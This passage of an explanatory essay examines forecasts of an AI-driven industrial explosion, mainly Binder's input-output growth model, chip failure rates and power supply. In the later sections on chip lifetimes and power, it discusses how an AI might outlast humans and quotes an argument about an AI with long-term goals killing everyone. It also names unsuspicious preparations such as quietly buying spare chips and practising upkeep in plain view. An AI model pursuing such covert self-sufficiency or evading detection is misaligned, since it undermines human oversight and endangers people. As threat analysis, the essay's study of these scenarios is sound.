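Davidson discussed the model again in January 2026 on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast* with his colleague Will MacAskill. The outline of the episode, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, renames the second stage "autonomous replicators" and the third "atomically precise manufacturing", but keeps the stages in the same order. "Autonomous replicators" fits the model better than "robot factories" because the stage requires the whole supply chain to reproduce itself, not just the final assembly line.

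They also discussed a case for doubling times of about a week. This is within the limit that Davidson and Hadshar set in 2025, so it doesn't necessarily mean that he expects the first robots to multiply any faster. They then discussed why the argument for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. More robots can make more robots even without new ideas, whereas AI research might slow down as good ideas become harder to find. The industrial explosion could still be slower.

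The two researchers also considered whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one. If so, the stages might not follow one another in one country, and the leader in AI research might be slow to automate its own mines and power plants.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved forward his expected date for the automation of AI research, because METR had found that AI was speeding up that research more than he had realized and that AI was also improving faster. He took this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate the research fully, and as moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate. Earlier research automation would bring forward directed labor, which needs only mental advances, but it would do less to shorten the time needed to build factories. The wait between automated research and self-copying industry could therefore grow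 even if both arrived sooner.

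## Damon Binder's input-output model of an automated economy

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, Damon Binder uses US input-output tables to compute how fast an economy without human workers could grow if it reinvested everything it made. He finds that it could double every year. His calculation includes the mines and power stations that Forethought's factory calculation leaves out.

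### A table for two industries

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Governments survey firms about what they buy and from which industries, and statisticians total the answers in a table with a row for each seller and a column for each buyer. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points.

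A made-up economy with two industries shows how the tables work. Power companies sell electricity, and machine makers sell machines and parts. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| Seller | Used up by power companies | Used up by machine makers | Replaces worn-out machines | Bought by households | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power companies | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Machine makers | 0 | 10 | 34 | 56 | 100 |

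Machine makers use 20 cents of power and 10 cents of parts for each dollar of machines they make. A companion table lists the equipment each industry holds. Power companies hold $4 of machines for each dollar of yearly output, or $240 billion in total, and machine makers hold $1, or $100 billion in total. A tenth of this equipment wears out every year, which accounts for the $34 billion of replacements. Households buy everything left over, so the economy doesn't grow.

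Now suppose that robots do all the work for nothing and households stop buying. Let *p* be the yearly output of power, *m* the yearly output of machines, and *g* the rate at which both grow. Only machine makers still buy power, so:

*p* = 0.2*m*

The machines made each year have to cover parts, replacements and new equipment:

*m* = 0.1*m* + 0.1(4*p* + *m*) + *g*(4*p* + *m*)

Since 4*p* + *m* equals 1.8*m*, the second line becomes *m* = 0.28*m* + 1.8*gm*, and *g* is 0.72 / 1.8, or 0.4 a year. The economy doubles about every 1.7 years. To grow that fast, it has to make $5 of machines for each dollar of power, up from less than $2.

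### The von Neumann growth rate

The rate of 0.4 is the invented economy's *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all it produces. Binder finds the same quantity for 398 American industries with one equation, which says that all output has to go somewhere:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *Bx*′ + *c* + *e*

| Symbol | Meaning | In the two-industry example |
|---|---|---|
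| *x* | Yearly output of each industry | Power 60, machines 100 |
| *A* | Goods used up per dollar of output | 20 cents of power and 10 cents of parts per dollar of machines |
| *D* | Goods that replace worn-out equipment, per dollar of output | 40 cents of machines per dollar of power, 10 cents per dollar of machines |
| *B* | Equipment and buildings held per dollar of yearly output | $4 of machines for power, $1 for machines |
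| *x*′ | Yearly increase in each industry's output | Zero |
| *c* | Household purchases | Power 40, machines 56 |
| *e* | Exports | None |

To find the maximum, Binder sets *c* and *e* to zero and lets every industry grow at the same rate *g*. If *v* lists the proportions in which the industries produce, the equation becomes:

(*I* − *A* − *D*)*v* = *gBv*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. In the example, *v* is 20 of power to 100 of machines. With 398 industries, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies to matrices without negative entries, guarantees that one mix of industries has the highest sustainable growth rate and includes a positive amount of every good. An economy with fixed recipes also drifts toward that mix whatever it starts with. *Input-Output Models in Economics* makes the same point, provided the relations between industries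 are linear and don't change over time.

In the general form of the model, described in QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, each activity consumes some goods and produces others, and two activities can make the same good in different ways. Binder's basic calculation instead gives each industry a single recipe, the average of what its plants did in 2017. He also adds $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on, which brings the total stock of equipment and buildings to about $34 trillion.

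### Robots and computing power as industries

Using robots would cost money, so Binder adds two industries to the 398. A robot industry makes robot bodies, which other firms buy and keep, as they would a truck. A computing industry runs data centers and sells computing services to the other industries, including the software that controls the robots.

In Binder's central case, a robot costs $30,000 and works almost all the time, so it replaces about four full-time workers who each cost $70,000 a year. That is roughly 10 cents of robots for each dollar of yearly wages for physical work. For computing, he uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about a quadrillion operations a second. An eight-processor server, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, could then replace about 130 workers, or 5 cents of data center for each dollar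 of wages. Humanoid robots have no mass-production recipe yet, so Binder combines the recipes for machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment.

On 9 May 2026 Binder recalibrated both industries to make them more realistic, which moderately lowered his growth rates. The figures here are the revised ones. The need for robots and computing power reduces growth from 0.61 to 0.56 a year if plants run as they do today.

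Binder also tests a case in which a robot body costs ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. Growth then falls to 0.33 a year, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. His later essay for general readers claims that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect the growth rate, which is hard to reconcile with his own table. The computing needed could also be much higher than in this case, because the estimate of the brain's computing power spans four orders of magnitude. If the central figure is in the middle of that range on a log scale, the top is a hundred times higher, whereas he tested only a tenfold increase.

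### From 1.38 a year to 0.32

The speed of growth also depends on how many hours plants run. Binder uses Census Bureau surveys of how much factories could make if they added shifts. The table gives annual growth rates, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night, with pauses for upkeep | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
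| Labor is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel production need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment takes a month to enter service and buildings take six | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an economy of robots to fall between the last two columns. It would then double every 9 to 14 months before accounting for consumption, which is the basis for the headline figure of "roughly every year".

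Delays matter more here than in an ordinary economy, because materials tied up in a half-built factory could have been used to expand production elsewhere. To account for this, Binder multiplies the equipment an industry needs by e^(*gL*), where *L* is the delay in years. In the invented economy, a half-year delay changes the equation to 0.72 = 1.8*g* × e^(0.5*g*), and growth drops from 0.40 a year to 0.34. He takes the effective delay for a building as half its construction time, since materials go in gradually until it opens.

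With paid labor and plants running day and night, a half-year delay for buildings gives growth rates between 0.58 and 0.68 a year, depending on how long equipment takes to arrive. Later in the series, Binder gives each industry its own delay and adds a wait for plants such as fabs that take months to start up properly. This changes the result only slightly, to 0.68 a year from 0.63 with two uniform delays. But he assumes that AI eliminates permitting time, and he leaves out the backlogs for turbines and transformers, reasoning that they reflect the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to build one. Leaving out the backlogs is reasonable for an economy already growing at full speed, but less so for the first years, when every buyer would be in the queue.

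The row for mining and fuel may also understate the drop in growth. Binder thinks that fourfold growth would largely exhaust the world's oil and that burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. When he models a fully electric economy with plants running day and night, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.50 a year with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries. The table's 0.70 reflects only part of that drop. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take about a year and a half to double, even before accounting for delays or consumption.

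He models consumption with a standard formula from growth theory, in which the chosen growth rate is (*g* − *ρ*) / *η*. *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. His figures fit a *ρ* of about 0.1 and an *η* of about 1.5. He puts more weight on the pressure of competition than on the formula. If two countries start at the same size and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces about twice as much after two years.

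Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 wealthy countries, using a coarser table of 45 industries. Leaving out Ireland and Britain, whose data he distrusts, the rates run from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. The United States also comes out at 0.54 by this method, so the result isn't specific to American industry, although these countries make things in broadly similar ways. Asked about China, he said he couldn't find reliable data but would expect somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labor and less capital.

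### One start date for every industry

These rates don't show which industries would be automated first, because Binder's model automates every industry at once and then grows them all at the same rate.

In the invented economy, growth depends heavily on automating everything together. Suppose robots could run the machine factories but power stations still needed people, and all the power workers were already busy. Households would keep their $40 billion of power, leaving machine makers with their $20 billion and unable to expand, however good their robots were. If workers who had left the machine factories staffed new power stations and doubled the output of power, machine makers could grow fourfold before they hit the limit again. Binder relies on a similar movement of workers when he argues that a few tasks that still need people wouldn't stop growth.

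The four links are also hard to distinguish in Binder's industry categories. Data-center upkeep is part of computing, fabs are part of electronics, and power stations are grouped with other utilities. Mining has its own category but makes up only about 1% of output.

The method does compute the mix of industries that a fast-growing economy needs. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and electronics from 1.1% to 6.4%. Robots would make up 1.4% and data centers 0.5%. Binder warns against taking the shares literally, since prices would shift, but the multiples are still informative. Relative to its size, today's economy makes about a sixteenth of the machinery it would need, and it has to close that gap before it can grow at full speed. This takes time and affects industries unequally, so the build-up is the only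 part of his model that yields a sequence.

### Building up from today's economy

Binder starts the build-up with a toy model. Investors divert part of the ordinary economy's output to an autonomous sector, which reinvests everything it makes:

*K*′ = *gK* + *sY*

*K* is the autonomous sector's capital, meaning its equipment and buildings, and *K*′ is how much that grows per year. *Y* is the ordinary economy's yearly output, which the model holds constant, *s* is the share of it that investors divert, and *g* is the von Neumann rate. Starting from nothing, the capital after *t* years is:

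*K* = (*sY* / *g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)

So the capital is worth a full year's GDP after ln(1 + *g*/*s*) / *g* years. At *g* = 0.69, which is a yearly doubling, that takes about 3.9 years if investors divert 5% of GDP (*s* = 0.05) and about 3.0 if they divert 10%. Halving *g* has a larger effect, lengthening the 5% case to 6.0 years.

Binder's own milestone comes later, when the autonomous sector's yearly output matches the old economy's. If each dollar of output required $3 of capital, the two cases would take about 5.4 and 4.5 years. He estimates that about 13% of American GDP now goes to physical capital. By his estimate, diverting all of it would double the economy in about five years, and diverting 0.1% of GDP would double it in about twelve. A small group of determined investors could therefore double the economy only about seven years later than a national effort would, if the goods they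 needed were available to buy.

Today's economy makes houses and services, but a robot economy needs machine tools, so Binder builds a second model with 71 industries. Each year a planner decides how much of every industry's capacity to use and where to install new equipment, and a computer searches for the fastest feasible plan. Consumption and trade continue as they are today. If the horizon is long enough, the planner's final goal hardly matters, because the best plan is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the desired goods only at the end, much as a driver on a long trip heads for the highway first.

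The invented economy behaves similarly. If households keep their $40 billion of power but give up new machines, leaving the machine makers something to invest, machine output doubles in about 2.1 years and power output in about 4.0. Power takes longer because most of it goes to homes at first, so the machine makers' own use has to quadruple before the total doubles. The second doubling of power takes only 2.4 more years because industry uses most of the power by then.

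In Binder's model, machinery and primary metals double within months because the United States makes so little of them now. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities are the slowest to double of the industries that matter for growth, partly because they are already large and partly because power plants need so much capital. Binder uses utilities as his best single measure of the economy's size.

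| Assumptions | Utilities reach 2× | Utilities reach 4× | Utilities reach 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor, plants run as now | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Paid robots and computing, plants run as now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Paid robots and computing, plants run day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The last row assumes that new plants work as soon as someone orders them. With a half-year delay and half of GDP invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Binder summarizes this as electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two. With a one-year delay and 30% of GDP invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster.

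If plants run day and night, the number of robots in Binder's model grows from almost none to about 20 million around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth, when it is doubling about once a year. Binder compares this with an Epoch AI analysis of humanoid supply chains, which found that factories might make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. He concludes that his projected growth isn't "manifestly insane". He thinks robots are a much smaller obstacle than energy and raw materials.

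*AI 2027* is faster than Binder's model. The scenario's economic zones would pass 20 million robots a little over two years after opening, even if their output never rose above a million a month. Part of the difference is that *AI 2027* has superintelligent managers, while Binder allows no new technology. The scenario's robot makers also start by converting old factories, whereas Binder finds that dismantling and reusing existing capital would bring the doubling of utilities forward by a few months at most, because most capital is either housing, which can't help build a factory, or already making things people want. These claims may be compatible, since conversion could produce the first few million robots quickly and still do little for the power supply, which is what Binder measures.

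Binder admits that the model starts with an automated economy that already works. In reality, investors would need time to begin, and robots would be slow at construction while they learned. But the economy might also have shifted toward robots and machine tools before AI could do everything. He doesn't estimate either effect. He also expects rising prices to draw more people into factories during the boom, so factory employment could reach a record during several years of rapid growth in the number of machines. The four-year and two-year figures are computed, but they measure how fast the power supply grows, not when power plants stop needing people.

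### Older recipes and cheaper machines

Binder's first two calculations assume the production methods of 2017, which firms chose when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. The next part of his series lets producers switch methods, but only to ones that exist or once existed.

Factories without people don't need offices, payroll departments or cabs on their vehicles. Removing these raises growth to 0.88 a year with construction delays included, and Binder is most confident about this change. The other three rest on rougher estimates. Plants at the 90th percentile of their industry get about 50% more out of their inputs than the average plant, and he guesses that AI management could close a third of the gap. Equipment could also be less durable, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years would be a negligible part of the total for almost all of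 its working life. Finally, since robots would cost about 8% of a current wage, firms could use more labor and fewer expensive machines. Together, the four changes raise growth to about 1.3 to 1.4 a year.

Binder also uses American input-output tables from 1947 onward. For seventy years manufacturers have been replacing workers with equipment, which raised both output per worker and the capital tied up in each ton of steel. As a result, the economy's von Neumann rate with free labor has more than halved since 1947. If robots are cheap, an older kind of mill with many workers and little machinery may be the better choice. Binder uses a program to pick the cheapest recipe from five different years for each of the 97 goods he can compare across time. That comes closer to the general von Neumann model, in which several activities can make the same good. Combined with the earlier savings, this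 raises the rate to between 1.7 and 1.8.

After these changes, his central estimate of the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. That is about twice as fast as his original result and close to the robot doubling times in Laine's scenario. The range is wide because much of the estimate rests on judgment. The savings on offices follow fairly directly from the tables, but the lifetimes of cheaper machines are engineering guesses. He also hasn't recalculated the effect of worse ores and scarcer fuels for the new recipes.

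In later work on energy, Binder identifies which industry limits growth by computing a *payback time* for each one, the time its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. No economy can grow faster than one divided by the longest payback time. With current technology and no offices, oil and gas extraction has the longest, at about 0.11 years, and the whole economy could grow at 1.15 a year. If solar panels supply the power, electricity generation has a payback time of 1.57 years, and the economy's maximum growth rate falls to 0.48 a year. The payback time for steel mills is about 0.05 years in either case, and for computing it is 0.03. *The AI Industrial Explosion* addresses this limit with a much lighter solar design that could reproduce itself within weeks. Even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5,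 because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

### What the model takes for granted

Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also run robots. He says remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, and an AI with those skills could operate machinery. People also already do skilled work through machines. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them.

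Steering a robot from another room is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could do that one by definition. That doesn't settle how much of a mine or a fab anyone could run through existing robots. Binder thinks clumsy hands would be enough, and points out that amputees farm and weld with a two-pronged hook that has no sense of touch. But many of them have a good hand on the other side, and nobody maintains a lithography machine with hooks. His evidence from remote control is also ambiguous. He notes that it was worth using only where a person couldn't be present, but that may be because the operator cost the same either way, or because working through a machine was slower.

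Binder assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, which makes his estimate low in most respects, as the later installments show. But the input-output tables average over each industry and describe an economy that imports many of its goods. His growth calculation has no trade, so it implicitly assumes that American industry could make everything it now imports, including the most advanced chips, with typical American production methods. That seems safe for most goods, but it ignores part of the difficulty of making chips.

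Binder's assumption of "no new technology" also needs qualifying. Cheap, reliable robots that can do any physical job don't exist, and neither does the AI to run them. Binder acknowledges this and means no improvement beyond what it takes to replace human labor. Read this way, the assumption is conservative, because it ignores everything a huge population of AI researchers might invent. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, and that automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

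Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder partly agrees. He thinks the usual forecast of slow growth rests on an unstated forecast that full automation won't happen, which he calls a claim about technology rather than economics. His model can't show which forecast about technology is correct.

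### Objections from readers

Several readers questioned whether there would be demand for all this output. One asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another answered that factories on an alien planet could keep doubling regardless of what the native animals wanted to buy. The first reader had assumed that people stay in control, and the reply was that an arms race could then drive demand without a natural limit. Binder similarly expects countries and firms to reinvest heavily for fear of falling behind. This makes very fast growth more likely in a world of rivals than in a contented one, but the input-output tables don't predict which kind of world it will be.

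A reader pointed out that four hours of batteries isn't nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed that storage could be expensive. The solar rate of 0.45 a year is therefore probably too high for the technology he assumed. The same reader noted that industry can already turn coal and gas into oil. Binder replied that his warning about oil applied only to today's production methods and that there were plenty of substitutes.

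One reader thought the estimate was much too slow. He calculated that a workshop able to copy itself would double in about a year, as Binder's economy does, but that most industrial processes run faster when everything is smaller. With machines a fifth of the normal size, he got a doubling time of about five weeks. He conceded that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and the tiny economy would still have to build full-sized goods at some point.

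The most serious objection came from a reader who had expected doubling the production of leading-edge chips to be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, and who doubted that this could be done every year with current technology. Binder answered that chips are too small a part of the necessary capital to hold the economy back, and that firms could make up for slow construction by building more fabs at once. The reader still doubted that spending more money would be enough to expand such a complicated industry so much, and suggested that the shortage might appear after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another comment distinguished the newest chips, whose lithography machines are hard to make in large numbers, from older types that are much easier to mass-produce.

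Binder's reply holds only if AI needs few chips. Data centers are 0.5% of output in his fast-growing economy because he gives them just enough computing power to replace the workers, and he assumes AI is about as efficient as the brain. AI research, or the billions of processors in Plan A, would add to that. He told the reader that AI a thousand times less efficient than he assumed could slow growth a lot, though probably not for long, because the cost of running AI keeps falling. He also acknowledged that he might have missed a chip shortage because his tables group fabs into a larger industry, and said he would separate them and check.

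## Data-center upkeep and power

Binder's model automates every industry on the same day, so the order of the four links has to be inferred from the work each involves. Data-center upkeep is the natural candidate to be automated first. Technicians work indoors, on flat floors, at controlled temperature and humidity, and handle servers in standard racks. There are also few sites. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023), which designs a robotic maintenance service for data centers, cites a count of 600 very large ones worldwide, with 219 more planned or under construction. Some of the biggest owners, such as Google and Microsoft, also build AI and could use their own models to maintain their data centers.

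The workload is small too. At the failure rate Wen and colleagues cite, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 80 to 96 failures a day. If each took two hours to fix by hand, ten robots working 20 hours a day at human speed could keep up, as could about 40 robots working a quarter as fast. Lee's worry about fragile robots matters less at this scale. In his debate with Cotra, Lee says an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid robots could manage even if they broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. He doubts that a thousand could sustain a whole civilization, but that is plenty for one data center.

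Published scenarios offer little support for the claim that data-center upkeep will be automated first. *AI 2027* mentions optimizing data centers but not repairing them, and Laine's list of robot jobs leaves out data-center technicians. Forethought suggests that the first autonomous robots may make more robots instead. Cotra's list of work begins with maintenance but doesn't forecast the order of automation. The claim therefore rests on argument at best, and much of that argument is inferred from how the work looks.

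The high cost of downtime is the usual reason to expect robots in data centers early, but it also gives owners a reason to be careful with them. A robot that knocks a coolant pipe loose in a working cluster can cost far more than the technician it replaced. Data centers also employ few people for their size, so replacing those workers saves little in wages.

### Who changes the broken part

Technicians swap failed servers, power supplies, network cables and optical modules. Cooling crews clean filters, service chillers and pumps, and look for leaks. Electricians test switchgear, backup batteries and diesel generators. According to RDP's *Day-2 Operations for Rack-Scale AI* (2026), a guide from a hardware seller, one rack of the newest AI hardware holds 72 GPUs, 18 switch chips, thousands of liquid-cooling joints and dense cabling. Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable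 GPU infrastructure at scale* warns that a problem in these systems can affect several linked trays, so operators may have to manage the trays together.

Much of what the industry calls automatic recovery happens in software. NVIDIA's *Which GPU systems detect a failing accelerator and resume the job* (2026) describes a product that finds a failing processor, isolates it and restarts the job without an engineer, but doesn't repair the processor. According to an engineer quoted by IEEE Spectrum, the most established use of AI in data centers is predicting when equipment will need service, such as an air-conditioning unit whose readings are rising faster than its neighbors', though a person still has to service it. Two-thirds of operators told the Uptime Institute in 2025 that they had trouble recruiting or keeping staff, which gives them a reason to want robots even if the wage savings are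 small.

RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) reports Google's 2024 announcement that it had just started deploying robots in its data centers. It also describes a drilling robot that a large cloud company used in ten phases of construction, at ten times human speed and with 99.97% accuracy. Drilling is one repeated task in an unfinished building, so this result is little evidence of whether robots can fix a working rack.

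Engineers who plan data centers in orbit have thought harder about robotic repair because they can't easily send a technician. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* estimates about 70 repairs a year for each megawatt, or roughly 190 a day for a gigawatt. Dedicated machines and robots under human supervision or remote control would do the standard swaps, and visiting robotic vehicles would bring heavy tools and replace broken robots. This would first require connectors that survive many uses, autonomous service machines with statistically proven reliability, and robots that can rescue other robots. A data center on the ground would need most of the same things to run without technicians on site.

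Some of the work is also outside the data center. Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cable or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it. If nobody does that job, even a data center with perfect robots loses its connection to other sites.

### How long the chips would last

Suppose people disappeared and a data center kept its power and cooling, but nothing replaced its failed chips. If the remaining chips fail at a constant annual rate *f*, the share left after *t* years is e^(−*ft*), and half are gone after ln 2 / *f* years. Published figures for *f* differ widely, so estimates of how long the chips would last do too.

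A common estimate of the GPU failure rate, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Lockwood, who compiles reliability data on large computers, lists 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, including 148 from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. Those 220 faults equal 1.3% of the number of GPUs, or 9% when annualized. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* extrapolates this to 27% over three years, or 24% with compounding. SpaceDaily later reported the 9% as Meta's own finding.

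However, a GPU that crashes may work again after a restart, so an interruption doesn't always mean a permanent failure. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned compilation of published data, estimates that about 4% of GPUs fail permanently each year. It checks this partly against a group of 608 H100s, in which eight had unrepairable memory faults within 146 days, or 3.3% a year from that cause alone. Eight failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

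In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Goedecke looks at Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of its best-cooled GPUs survived three years, a loss of under 2% a year. Six-year survival in the same part of the machine ranged from over 90% in the coolest positions to just over 60% in the warmest, which implies losses of 2% to 8% a year. Modern chips draw more power, so they may fail faster than Titan's did.

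Goedecke also traces the popular claim that GPUs last "three years at the most" to an anonymous Google employee whose remarks an investor posted online. A firm that sells insiders' knowledge probably paid the employee for the interview. Two critics cited by SpaceDaily also give two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six. The dispute is largely about when newer chips make an old one no longer worth the electricity it uses, so an AI system that couldn't get newer chips would keep the old ones running.

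| Yearly failure rate | Where it comes from | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Titan's best-cooled GPUs | 94% | 90% | 82% | 35 years |
| 4% | Estimated permanent failures in recent GPUs | 89% | 82% | 67% | 17 years |
| 9% | Llama 3 interruptions, if each one were a dead chip | 76% | 64% | 41% | 8 years |
| 33% | An average life of three years | 37% | 19% | 4% | 2 years |

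The formula assumes that old chips are no more likely to fail than new ones. If chips wear out, few fail in the early years and many more fail later. Reliability engineers often model wear with a Weibull distribution, in which the fraction surviving to time *t* is e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*) and a *k* above 1 means that the failure rate rises with age. With *k* = 3 and the same 82% left after five years, 20% would remain after ten, instead of 67%.

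A more immediate problem is that chips work in groups. If one dead GPU disabled an eight-GPU server and nobody could repair it, servers would fail at eight times the rate of single chips. At 4% a year per chip, half the servers would fail in about two years. If one dead GPU disabled a 72-GPU rack, half the racks would fail in three months. Software that isolates a bad chip and uses the other 71 avoids this, so recovery software like Nvidia's would matter more in an abandoned data center than in a staffed one. Pumps, power supplies and network switches would fail too, and a dead pump is harder to isolate than a dead chip.

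Spare machines would let an AI system run for a while without replacing failed chips. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which covers two and a half years of errors on the Delta research supercomputer, projects that large systems need 5–20% extra capacity to handle GPU failures. An AI system that started with 20% more chips than it needed could still have enough after about four and a half years at a 4% annual failure rate, or two years at 9%.

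This decay limits how long AI could wait for new chips. An AI population that could survive on half of its hardware would have about 17 years if it lost 4% a year, or about 8 years if it lost 9%. It would have longer if it learned to run on less computing power, as Cotra expects. If single faults disabled whole servers, it might have only a couple of years.

The research group AI Impacts argues that because GPUs last five to seven years, an AI with long-term goals wouldn't kill everyone before testing that it could rebuild its whole supply chain. It adds that people would notice an AI practicing chipmaking or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. A reader replied that this argument overlooks obvious partial solutions, and asked what a human with the influence of a mid-sized tech company's finance chief could do to help AI keep running without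 people. One such step would be buying spare chips, which nobody would find suspicious. Robots that owners install to fix servers would also let an AI practice upkeep in plain view for years, while chipmaking is harder to practice unnoticed.

### Running the power stations that already exist

The failure rate of chips hardly matters without electricity. The Roko Report, a newsletter, describes a scenario in which people vanish. Fossil-fuel plants run out of fuel, nuclear plants shut themselves down, and dams supply power only intermittently because nobody maintains the grid. Cloud AI goes offline permanently within 30 days, and the last cooling pumps fail within 100. The newsletter gives no sources for these dates, but fuel and repairs would run short long before chips did.

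A power station's control room could be among the easier parts to automate, because much of an operator's work there is watching instruments and adjusting settings. The rest of the work is physical. Crews unload coal, replace valves, seals and pumps, and open up turbines during planned shutdowns, while line workers repair cables after storms. Stations also differ in age, design and fuel much more than server racks do, so a robot that has learned to work in one station may be of little use in the next.

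An AI that had prepared could last longer than a month. With most customers gone, a data center might be a power station's only important load, but many large coal units can't run steadily much below a third of full power, so a coal pile that normally lasts 60 days would last at most about six months. Nuclear reactors typically run for one and a half to two years between refuelings, and without people their weak point would be maintenance. Gas plants are more vulnerable because they usually depend on a pipeline whose compressors also need power and repair.

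Solar panels need no fuel, but they need storage. Vernon's *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* sizes a solar supply for a data center with no grid connection and 18 hours of batteries. Getting through the gloomiest winter day would take 1,477 megawatts of panels in Tucson and 4,216 in San Antonio. Vernon calls these arrays prohibitively large and keeps diesel generators for the worst days. That is sensible for a company, but an AI without people would have to replace the fuel deliveries that the generators depend on.

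### A solar system that copies itself

Keeping old power stations running would let AI survive, but growth needs new supply. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder designs a solar power system that uses as little material as possible, because its growth is limited by its *energy payback time*, the time a system takes to produce the energy used to make it. A panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. As with Binder's industries, the growth rate can't exceed 1/*T*, where *T* is the payback time, so the energy supply can't double in less than about 0.69*T*.

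Binder's solar panel design is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over crops, that robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimeter thick. A square meter weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in 1.2 days. Today's silicon panels take about a year, mostly because their makers build them to last for decades. Binder's film lasts one year, which is enough when the amount of equipment doubles every few weeks or months.

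The rest of the system takes more energy to build than the panel. Copper cables carry the current to a converter, which raises the voltage for an aluminum transmission line. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning rust into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again. The energy needed to build a system that sends its power 1,000 kilometers is as follows.

| Part | Energy to make it, per watt delivered (megajoules) | Days to pay back |
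|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Storage for one night | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Whole system | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Without storage, a line of this length would have to carry the noon peak and would need about 2.5 times as much conductor, which would raise the payback time to 12.3 days.

The factories that make all this also take energy to build, and in a fast-growing system they are always young, so they have had little time to earn it back. Binder estimates this cost for 36 processes. An aluminum smelting cell, for example, handles as much energy in 16 days as it took to build. Adding up the processes makes the payback time depend on the growth rate *g* per day:

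*T* = 10.4 + 154*g*

Since *g* can't exceed 1/*T*, the fastest growth rate satisfies 154*g*² + 10.4*g* = 1, which gives *g* = 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays in supply and construction raise the doubling time to 16 days. With factories as heavy as today's, the estimate is 32 days. Across the designs considered, the doubling time stays between ten days and a month even if every step in the supply chain loses 12 days to transport.

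Some of the inputs behind these figures are guesses. Binder had Claude, an AI model, size the factories and estimate how long each would take to build, and most of its build-time estimates were two to three weeks. Tesla took 168 days to build its Shanghai car plant. Using 168 days for every factory in Binder's method lengthens the doubling time to about a month, so the conclusion holds even if construction is much slower. Companies haven't yet deployed perovskite cells of this kind at scale. The battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would have to last a year, or nearly 9,000 hours. Binder's fallback is a simpler catalyst, with which the battery would return 50% of the stored energy instead of 55%.

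The new design has nearly 13 hours of battery storage, up from the four that a reader had criticized. That is enough for a night but not for a week of cloud. Storing three full days would raise the payback time from about 10 days to 20, before counting the extra panels needed to recharge the batteries. Cloudy weather therefore lengthens the payback time, but not to the one year of today's panels. It could matter much more to a system that lacks the resources to build for the worst week, which is the problem Vernon found.

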